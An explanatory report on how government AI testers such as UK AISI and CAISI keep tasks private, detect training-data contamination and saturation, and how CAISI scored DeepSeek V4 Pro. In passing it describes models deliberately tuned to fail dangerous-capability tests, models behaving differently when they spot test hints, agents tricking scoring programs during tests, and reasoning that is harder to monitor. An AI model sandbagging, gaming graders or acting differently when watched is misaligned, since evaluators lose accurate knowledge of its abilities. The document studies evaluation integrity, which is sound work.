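# Private test tasks in government evaluation of AI models: contamination, saturation and the cost of secrecy

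## Why government testers keep tasks unpublished

A private task is a test task that the tester has not published, and a set of such tasks is a held-out suite. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere test successive generations of AI models to learn what the models can do in general, and whether one could help somebody break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The institutes keep many of their tasks private, mainly because developers train models on enormous quantities of text from the internet. Once a task and its solution are online, a later model may have been trained on both, and its high score may come from memory. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests, and it does not last forever if the tester keeps using the same suite.

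### The institutes and their work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British government's science department. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. It tests whether models could help people hack or misuse chemistry or biology, whether they can carry out long sequences of actions on their own, how they affect their users, and how well their safeguards hold. Some tests are sets of questions, and a second model marks the answers against an expert's rubric. Others give the model tools and a goal, often as a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string. Cavanaugh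 and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Testing there is voluntary too. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to examine their models before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also tests models whose developers have signed no agreement. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is open-weight, so anybody can download and run its parameters. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for such testing in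 August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute. The country works with Britain, the United States and seven other members in a network of state testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private to lower the risk that models have trained on them.

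All these bodies have a reason to run the same suite on successive models. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, list tracking capability trends as one use of evaluations. If the tasks change along with the models, a rising score may only mean that the tasks got easier. The AI Security Institute found, for instance, that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Measuring that gap requires running older and newer models on the same tasks, or on tasks carefully matched in difficulty.

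### Contamination and saturation

Suppose a tester writes a hundred programming tasks and publishes them all in January. In one task, the model must find and fix a fault in a small program that calculates library fines. The program charges for one day too many whenever a loan runs across 29 February. Model A, whose developer had stopped collecting training text the year before, solves 40 of the hundred tasks. It fails the library task because it rewrites the code that handles weekends, which was already correct.

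Over the spring, somebody posts the library program on a forum with a two-line fix, somebody else copies all hundred tasks into a public code repository, and a blogger explains where Model A went wrong. The text the developer then gathers to train Model B includes all of this. Given the library task, Model B writes the two-line fix straight away. But it fails just as Model A did when the same program has a different fault, such as losing an hour when the clocks change.

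This is called contamination, which means that test tasks or their solutions are present in a model's training data. It happened in the story without anyone cheating. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes the same thing happening to real benchmarks, which people copy into repositories, forums and derived datasets so quickly that developers have trouble keeping them out of the next training run.

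Memorising test tasks can inflate a model's score. Let *p* be the share of unseen tasks that a model can solve and *c* the share of the suite that it has memorised. On the crude assumptions that the model always solves memorised tasks and that these are no harder or easier than the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that can solve 40% of unseen tasks would therefore score 40% if it had memorised none of the suite and 70% if it had memorised half.

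A suite of tasks saturates when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. This can happen even if the tasks never leak. Some generations after a tester writes a hundred secret tasks, one model might solve 98 of them and another 99, both legitimately, and the suite could no longer rank the two. In a test of dangerous abilities, losing the upper bound is worse than losing the ranking. A score of 40% is evidence that harder tasks are beyond the model, whereas 99% leaves open how much harder a task it could solve.

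A private suite can saturate without any leak, and contamination can make a suite look saturated when it isn't. Suppose two models can solve 40% and 60% of unseen tasks, and each has memorised nine tenths of the suite. If they get every memorised task right, they score 94% and 96%. With a hundred tasks, the sampling error on each score is about two points, so the test can't reliably detect the large difference in skill. The tester needs to know which problem it faces, because true saturation can only be fixed with harder tasks, whereas new tasks of the same difficulty would be enough to fix contamination.

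The best evidence on saturation comes from public leaderboards. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 widely used text benchmarks and divided the gap by its estimated uncertainty. They classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already highly saturated. Hiding a task does not make it harder, and saturation appeared about the same in public and private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn against relying on a hidden test set alone. However, their comparison included only four private benchmarks, all with published leaderboards that developers could aim at, so it is thin evidence about a government suite whose scores are mostly unpublished.

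Hiding a task does not prevent every kind of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways a model can get an answer without earning it, and argues that holding tasks out prevents only one, in which the task itself gets into the training data. A model may instead have been trained on the source from which the tester wrote the task. If the library fault came from a real bug report in a public software project, the report and its fix were probably online long before the tester wrote the task. Angulo and colleagues consider this endemic in expert fields such as cybersecurity and law, where somebody has to document the truth publicly before anybody can write a question about it. The other three are an outcome that became known after the tester wrote the question, a pattern so common in training that a new task offers nothing new, and test-time lookup,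 in which an agent finds the answer during the test. They call all five contamination, while the narrower meaning given above covers only the first.

Testers commonly refresh a worn-out suite by adding, replacing or retiring tasks so that it keeps measuring newer models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this on a schedule. In each round, the tester would retire a fixed fraction of the questions and release them for others to inspect. But earlier models were not tested on the new questions, so each refresh weakens the comparison over time that repeated testing was meant to provide.

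### Three reasons for secrecy

The most familiar reason for keeping tasks unpublished is to prevent developers from accidentally training models on them, as in the library story. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the plan for a programme that tests submitted models on data NIST does not release, lists this among the programme's purposes. If accidental training were the only concern, measures well short of full secrecy might be enough. A tester can publish its tasks with a canary string, a unique code that lets a developer filter the files out of its training data. This works as long as the developer filters them out and anyone who copies the tasks also copies the code.

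Testers also keep tasks private to prevent developers from tuning their models to them. A canary string doesn't stop a developer who wants a better score. Some tuning is blatant, such as training on the test questions, but it can also be hard to detect. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching text miss such rewordings. Developers can also tune to the tasks without intending to cheat. For example, a developer who has seen the library task might commission a thousand exercises in date arithmetic. The model would improve at date arithmetic, but its score would then overstate its skill at everything else the hundred tasks were supposed to sample.

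In tests for dangerous abilities in chemistry or hacking, a developer who wants to release a model has reason to prefer a low score, and one who knew the questions could train the model to fail them. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute raised the possibility that somebody might manipulate a system to fail particular tasks, making the results a poor guide to its real abilities. Accidental contamination normally raises scores, but deliberate tuning can also lower them, so a tester cannot simply treat a suspect score as an upper limit.

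The remaining reason is that some tasks are hazardous to publish. A good question about a step in making a toxic agent, with a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, gives partial instructions for making it. UK AISI has a set of biology and chemistry questions that pose this risk. It also says that working out how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific methods and the people who might use them. NIST mentions data "where public distribution is undesired" separately from contamination.

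Institutes tend to give these reasons together, but they justify different amounts of secrecy, for different lengths of time and against different people. A tester can publish the library task as soon as it is retired, but a hazardous rubric remains just as hazardous after retirement. A developer's own biosecurity staff could probably read that rubric without harm to the public, but secrecy against tuning is meant to keep it from their employer. An outsider who asks for old tasks therefore has a strong case if the tester withheld them to prevent contamination, and a weak one if it withheld them because they were hazardous.

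### Degrees of privacy

Between publishing everything and showing nobody anything there are several intermediate arrangements, and they protect against the three dangers unequally.

| Arrangement | Accidental training | Tuning by developers | Spread of hazardous material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Tasks public, answers withheld | Weak: others work out the answers and post them | Very weak | Only if the harm lies in the answers |
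| Part released, the rest private | Good for the private part | Partial: the sample shows the style | Good, if the sample is harmless |
| Shown to a few third parties | Good, if none of them leaks | Good, if none of them is a developer | Depends on their security |
| Never sent outside the tester | Good | Best available | Best available |

Withholding answers helps least when they are easy to work out. For example, any competent programmer could write the missing fix for the library program in a few minutes. Releasing only some of the tasks also lets the tester compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks, but developers can use the public ones to see what to train for.

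NIST's programme nearly fits the last row of the table. Developers bring their models to NIST, where the test data stay, but outside providers contribute the datasets, so at least one party besides NIST has seen each of them. The public has to take more on trust with suites further down the table. Wohnig and colleagues object to private benchmarks because whoever curates one has sole control over access, updates and scoring.

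### How testing wears privacy down

A tester may have sent an unpublished test suite to outside companies many times. Most leading models are closed, and the developer or a partner cloud company runs them on its own servers, so the tester has to send the tasks there. Every request contains the text of a task and, if the model is working as an agent, the files and error messages too. One run is rarely enough, and the network's guide advises several trials per question. Ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks leave a thousand transcripts on the company's servers.

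Before the scored run, testers try out prompts and tools to get the best performance from the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests doing this on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the other 20 to 30% for the final score. The split is meant to stop testers from fitting their methods to the questions they will report on. It also limits exposure, because the reserved questions are sent to the model only in the final run, though they are sent out again when the next model is tested.

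Testing also exposes the tasks to the company whose next model the institute will want to test, and that company can train on whatever it has logged, by accident or on purpose. UK AISI has responded by seeking guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and by telling them enough to trust the results without revealing its full method. It has no power to compel companies, so it has to negotiate these terms while relying on their cooperation. Secure enclaves, which encrypt data even while a computer is working on it, are one technical alternative. Testers can avoid the problem altogether with open-weight models by running them on their own hardware with no outside connection, so CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro more privately than a closed American model.

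If a logged task ends up in training data, the developer will probably not tell the tester. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 prominent language models in October 2024 and found that only 9 came with any information on the overlap between training and test data, according to *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025). Some of the remaining developers may have had nothing to report, and others may never have checked. To find out whether a task has leaked, a tester has to look for signs in the model's behaviour.

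## How a tester can tell that a model has seen its tasks

How well a tester can check for a leak depends mostly on what the developer lets it see. It could search the training text for the tasks, or use the model's parameters to measure how much probability the model assigns to their wording. A government institute testing a closed model usually has access to neither, so it has only scores and transcripts to work with. The checks are worth making because leaks are common, at least for public benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leakage in about half of the 31 models it covered.

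### Searching the training text

The tester cuts each task into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and searches the training text for each run. A match on a stock phrase is weak evidence, but a match on sixty words of the library program, including its odd variable names, is hard to explain unless the task is in the training text. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports such matches between public benchmarks and several open collections of training text.

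Government testers rarely have the training text of the models they test, and even open-weight models are usually released without it. A developer could search the text for a tester's private tasks, but the tester would have to hand them over first, which would itself be a leak.

The tester would also have to trust the developer's answer. OpenAI reported no contamination in the problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, on which it tested GPT-4. *Language model developers should report* (2024) says the model was later shown to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. A search of the training data also misses reworded tasks, as developers' own filters do, and a match doesn't show that the model learned anything from the task.

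### Canary strings

A tester can check for contamination with a canary string, a long random code placed in every file of the suite. The simplest check is to give a new model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the rest. If 16 hexadecimal characters are missing, a guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right, so if the model completes the code, the code was almost certainly in its training data.

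A more sensitive check needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text. As the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes it, the tester compares the probability of the canary with those of random strings of the same length. If only 5 of 999 random strings are more probable than the canary, an unseen canary would rank that high only 0.6% of the time.

A model's failure to recognise the canary string is much harder to interpret. The developer may have used the string to filter the files out, as intended. It may also have deleted the string and kept the tasks, or trained on copies that never contained it. A model can also know a famous canary without having seen any of the tasks, because people quote the string in papers and blog posts.

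A secret canary avoids that, and a tester could give each company a different one to find out whose logs a leak came from. But the string has to be in the material the tester sends. An odd code in the prompt is a strong hint that this is a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when they get such hints.

### Likelihood tests

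A language model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Its loss on the text is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Loss tends to be low on text the model trained on, but it is also low on text that is easy to predict, so the tester needs something to compare the task with.

One good test compares the published order of the tasks with random orders. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) lists tests based on reordering, including one by Oren and colleagues, among the statistical methods for detecting contamination. Suppose a benchmark file lists a hundred tasks in an arbitrary order. If a model has never seen the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to receive a high probability. The tester computes the model's probability for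 the whole file in the published order and then in, say, 999 random orders. If *k* of the shuffled files are at least as probable as the published one, the chance of the published order ranking that high without a leak is (*k* + 1)/1000. Every version contains the same tasks, so easy tasks or a predictable style cannot cause a false alarm.

The test fails if the leak did not preserve the order of the tasks. It would work on the public repository that holds all hundred tasks of the earlier example, but not on the forum post about the library program. It would also fail on a company's logs if the tester had sent each task separately and in a different order each time. The test can give a false alarm if the author sorted the tasks by topic or difficulty, because even a model that had never seen them could then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

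The main obstacle is access to the model. CAISI could run every likelihood test on its own machines with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. To audit token probabilities on a closed model, testers generally need the weights, and most struggle to get them. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Some companies return token probabilities through their ordinary interface, but the tester would have to send them the private tasks in plain text.

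### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of a leak by deliberately adding copies of a test to the training text of small models. They trained the models, which had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, from scratch. The test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The training text contained no copies for some models, and 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162 copies for others.

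Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores. At around a hundred copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. The loss on the correct solutions, on the other hand, fell from the first copy. The researchers fitted a curve to it for each number of copies *R*:

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became. *E* was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. A single copy was enough to bring the loss of almost all the models below 3.594, which no amount of clean training would have done if the curve holds indefinitely. A likelihood test could therefore reveal a leak long before the leak affected any model's score. This is in some tension with work by Hayes and colleagues, who found that tests of whether a model trained on a particular text have limited power.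 Schaeffer and colleagues do not resolve the conflict.

They also tested the models on reworded problems with the same numbers, and on problems with the same wording but different numbers. Either way, the scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had never seen the test, because the contaminated models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also exposed memorisation. An increase from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but it cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Each random pick can lead the model away from the memorised solution, and a model that can't do the mathematics cannot recover. This is more likely to happen in long solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, the higher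 temperature removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and practically all of it at 400 tokens.

Training on more new text weakened the effect of a leak. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems reduced the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test. It increased the loss of models trained on more copies, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. A developer can therefore make a leak harder to detect without knowing about it.

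The thresholds in this experiment probably don't apply to frontier models. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text, a far larger share than one institute's leaked suite would make up of a frontier model's training text. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The small models also had almost no ability to solve the problems without having seen them, so every correct answer was a sign of memorization, whereas a frontier model might solve most of them unseen.

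### Matched public and private tasks

A tester without access to token probabilities can compare a model's scores on public and private tasks. Ideally, the tester writes 400 tasks to the same specification, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private. A later model that has learned the public tasks should score higher on them than on the private ones.

Suppose the model solves 80% of the 200 public tasks and 66% of the 200 private ones. The standard error of the gap is

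√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. The gap of 14 points is 3.2 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 23 points. On the crude model of memorisation in the previous section, where a score equals *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, the model has memorised around 41% of the public tasks.

Now suppose the tester had only 40 tasks in each set. The same percentages would give a standard error of 9.8 points and an interval from about −5 to 33. This interval is consistent with either no leak or a very large one. If the true gap is 14 points, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it 89% of the time with 200 tasks in each set, but only 30% of the time with 40. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 154 tasks in each set. If the leak added only 5 points, the tester would need about 1,350.

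Government suites are often much smaller than that. Hamin and Edelman looked for cheating in tests with 15, 40 and 498 tasks, the largest of which, SWE-bench Verified, is a public benchmark. The smallest, CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, mixes public and private tasks in which agents exploit known software flaws. If eight of its 15 tasks were public and seven private, the standard error at the success rates above would be 23 points, so only a gap of about 45 points or more would count as significant.

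Running each task ten times gives a better estimate of the model's success rate on each of the 40 tasks, but with only 40 tasks, one set may still happen to be easier than the other. Writing the tasks in pairs, with each private task a close variant of a public one, helps more. If the correlation between the results within a pair is 0.5, the standard error with 40 pairs falls from 9.8 to 7.0 points, which makes a 14-point gap just about significant. The network's guide advises evaluators to use a power analysis to decide how many questions they need. A tester that also wants to detect leaks should run this analysis for the gap between the public and private scores as well as for the score itself.

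The comparison is weaker when the tasks were not split between the two sets at random. A model may do worse on a private suite such as PortBench, CAISI's set of coding tasks, than on public benchmarks because the private tasks are harder. The tester can check this by running an older model that finished training before the public tasks appeared. If that model shows the same gap, difficulty is the likely cause.

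### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

The GPT-4 result on Codeforces came from another kind of comparison, between tasks published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more text. A tester only needs to be able to run the model to make this comparison. But the cutoff date has to be correct, and outsiders have to trust the developer about that.

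A drop in score on the newer tasks can have several causes. Angulo and colleagues arrange their five kinds of leak by the safeguard each one gets past, so a tester can see which problems remain after taking a given precaution.

| Kind of leak | Safeguard that it gets past | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the task is in the training text | None | Keeping the task private |
| Derivative: the source of the task is in the training text | Keeping the task private | Checking where tasks come from; combining several sources in one task |
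| Temporal: the model trained on news of the outcome | Checking the sources, which are older than the outcome | Asking about matters still unresolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional: the pattern of the task is familiar | Writing the task after the cutoff | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test | Everything that concerns training | Isolating the test and reading transcripts |

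A date split can expose any of the first three kinds but doesn't tell them apart. Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative leaks by asking whether keeping the task private would have prevented the exposure. If a model does suspiciously well on a private hacking task, the developer may have trained on the tester's requests, or a public bug report may have exposed the model to the same flaw. A new no-logging agreement would help only in the first case.

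OpenAI made a date split in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. *ExploitBench* (2026) is a public benchmark of attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It contains 41 flaws that V8's developers have already fixed. For each flaw, the agent gets the vulnerable source code and the history of changes up to the fix, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

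OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the model's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control of the program. Whether this is contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Somebody attacking an outdated browser would use any flaw they remembered, but the task was to exploit a particular one.

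According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this concern led the company to build an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%.

Memory may not explain all of Astra's 61-point drop, because the two scores measure different things. The original benchmark gives partial credit for 16 steps towards a full attack and combines five attempts at each flaw. The newer set's score counts only full attacks. Since 39.0% of 20 tasks is not a whole number, OpenAI presumably averaged that score over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of success at every attempt on every flaw, taking the best of five would raise its score on the same tasks to 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, taking the best of five would add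 nothing. Astra is probably somewhere between these cases, so the difference in scoring alone could account for anything from very little to most of the drop.

The newer tasks were probably also harder. The original benchmark runs V8 by itself, while the new one also uses official releases of Chrome. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not permit a full attack, which would make a score of 100% impossible. Sol also did much worse on the new set. OpenAI attributes part of this to a limit of 300 turns, but Sol still reached only 11.5% with fewer limits. That suggests the new tasks are harder in general, although Sol may also have trained on the old flaws, which could explain part of the drop. The most useful missing number is Astra's rate of full attacks per attempt on the original 41 flaws, which would at least allow both sets to be compared under the same scoring rule.

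### Reading transcripts

A transcript may show a model giving an answer without doing the work needed to find it. In the library task, a model that doesn't know the answer has to open the program, try some loan dates, notice the extra day in February and edit the code. A model that has memorised the fix may go straight to the two lines that need changing.

CAISI has too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses AI models to review them. Hamin and Edelman found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, and then have people check the flags. One way to do this was to give the reviewers the intended solution and have them flag every success that differed from it. Such a reviewer would probably catch Astra departing from the intended solution to use a flaw it remembered. But a model that has memorised the intended solution will submit it, and the reviewer will not flag it.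 To find memorised answers, a reviewer would have to look for successes that match the intended solution too closely and skip the steps that lead to it.

This method requires no access to the training data, but it works much better if the tester can read the model's reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls the reasoning especially important because it often reveals a model's intent before the model acts. Developers of closed models may withhold the reasoning, and it is becoming less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, in part because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. A missing step is also not much evidence by itself, because a good programmer who has never seen the library task might spot the fault at once. It is a reason to try the model on an altered version of the task.

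### What UK AISI and CAISI have said about training leaks

CAISI's published account of cheating in its tests, by Hamin and Edelman, covers agents that find answers or trick the scoring program during the test. They mention training-data contamination only to distinguish it from this kind of cheating. They suggest that benchmark developers share written solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data. They do not describe a procedure for finding out whether a model has trained on one of CAISI's tasks, or estimate how often this has happened.

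The international network's guide advises testers to keep questions or answers private, but it contains no method for detecting a leak. For advice on transcripts, it refers readers to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI. The paper sets out a general procedure and applies it to the 40 public hacking tasks of Cybench to check that the test had worked as intended. A tester could use the same procedure to look for memorised answers. UK AISI also seeks no-logging promises from developers, but it can't use them to determine whether a leak has happened.

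The institutes may well run checks that they don't describe. They have some reason for secrecy, because a developer who knew exactly how a tester looked for leaks could train a model to pass. But readers of a published score then can't tell whether the tester checked for leaks. Angulo and colleagues propose that whoever publishes a score should state, for each kind of leak, whether they controlled for it, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Publishers would also have to say whether they could not check, did not check, or know and won't tell. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and test reports that Angulo and colleagues audited, only 5% fully described their controls against direct leaks.

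### A leaked private task with no public twin

Suppose an institute wrote 40 chemistry questions in 2024, published none of them, and has since sent them to five companies' servers to test each new model. In 2026 one company's model scores 95%, up from 70% for its predecessor. The company may have trained it on logs of the earlier tests, or the model may be better at chemistry.

Most of the methods above can't be used here. The institute can't search the company's training text. It put no canary in the questions, and it sent them one at a time, so there is no order to test. It has no public set for comparison. All the questions are older than the cutoff, and because the answers are short facts, a transcript would show little working to check.

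The institute can still compare models from different companies. A leak from one company's logs should help only that company's models. If the new model correctly answers questions that every rival gets wrong, but misses some that they all get right, the institute has grounds for suspicion. But training on a lot of chemistry data that the company had bought would produce a similar pattern.

The better option is to write the missing variants. Experts could change the compound or the conditions in each question so that the answer changes but the difficulty doesn't. They should settle on the changes before seeing any scores, as Angulo and colleagues recommend, or they may end up picking the ones that give the result they expect. Even with only 40 questions in each set, a model that scores 95% on the originals and 75% on the variants shows a gap of 2.6 standard errors. If it scores 85% on the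 variants, the gap is 1.5 standard errors, and the institute still couldn't tell whether the model had seen the originals. The variants may also be a little harder, so the institute would want to run both sets on a model from before 2024 too.

An institute could write 80 questions at the start, send companies 40 chosen at random and keep the rest private. The private questions would make a better comparison than variants written afterwards, because the two sets would otherwise differ only by chance. But to test a closed model on the private questions, the institute has to send them to the company, and after that they are no longer unseen.

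## The American private coding benchmark and DeepSeek V4 Pro

When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the open-weight model itself, so it did not have to send its tasks to the developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI pointed out that its tests included non-public benchmarks, but it did not say that DeepSeek had trained its model on the public ones or tuned it to them. CAISI's scores are not good evidence for that inference, which readers could easily draw, but they don't rule it out either.

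### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The last row of the table gives each model's combined score, on a scale explained below.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
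| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
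| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model was within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, and ahead on four of those six. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI described two benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated. One was PortBench, which it built itself. The other was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls the set "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen it.

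Unlike the two held-out benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond uses challenges that were available before CAISI tested models on them. CAISI assembled it from 285 difficult hacking challenges on pwn.challenge, a platform that Arizona State University developed, and people who had solved them could have posted their solutions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, lists the benchmark as public. So relative to Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's model did about as badly on a public hacking benchmark as on the two held-out ones.

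DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking challenges is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to predict its results on the rest.

CAISI derived the two-month figure from DeepSeek's benchmark results, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. But in its technical report, which Willison quotes in *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek said that the model was marginally worse than GPT-5.4 and trailed the frontier by approximately three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats this as an admission that the model is not competitive with the American frontier. CAISI's estimate of the lag was two to five months longer than the one DeepSeek stated, not six months longer as the two-month figure implies.

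### What PortBench asks

In PortBench, an agent gets a working command-line program (one that people use by typing commands) and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. For example, the agent might have to take a Python program that counts the words in a file and rewrite it in Rust. The new version should give the same count as the original for an ordinary file, and behave the same way when the file is empty or doesn't exist. A tester can check this by typing the same commands into both programs, whatever languages they are in.

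CAISI said in May that it planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench. In July it added that the score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passed. The test cases are hidden from the agent, which might otherwise write a program that merely printed the expected outputs. A program that passes 30 of 40 test cases would score 75%. DeepSeek may therefore have scored 44% by getting most of the programs partly right, so the score is not the share of programs it ported correctly. CAISI does not explain whether "maximum" refers to the best of several attempts or to the best version within one attempt.

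Every model ran in the same simple agent program, which let it reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. The limit was a million weighted tokens. Each output token counted as one, each new input token counted as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, added a further 0.02.

Neither assessment lists the programs or languages, gives a sample task, or states the number of tasks. The July report does give the standard errors, which imply a maximum number of results. DeepSeek's PortBench score was 43.8%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the variance can't exceed 0.438 × 0.562, or about 0.246. Dividing this by 0.054² gives 84, so DeepSeek's score is based on at most about 84 independent results, and probably fewer, since partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

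It would be useful to know where the programs came from. If CAISI took them from open-source projects, most models have probably trained on the originals, and perhaps on ports that other programmers have written. PortBench could then have what Angulo and colleagues call a derivative leak, even though its tasks are private.

### Who could have seen the tasks

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent nothing to DeepSeek's commercial service or to other companies that host the model, so DeepSeek had no logs of the test to train on.

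The American models were closed, so CAISI queried them through cloud services, which left PortBench better protected from the Chinese developer than from the American ones. If its tasks ever leak through testing, the leak is more likely to help the next American model and make the Chinese lag look longer than it is. Nothing published suggests that this has happened. PortBench was also fairly new. It was not among the eight benchmarks CAISI reported on in December 2025, when it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

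When an evaluator runs a model itself, a mistake in the setup can lower the model's scores. To rule this out, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions.

### How nine scores became eight months

CAISI combined the results using item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. Psychometricians developed it for exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and it uses the simplest version, in which a task has only one parameter, its difficulty. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

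*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. *p* approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI looks for the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks.

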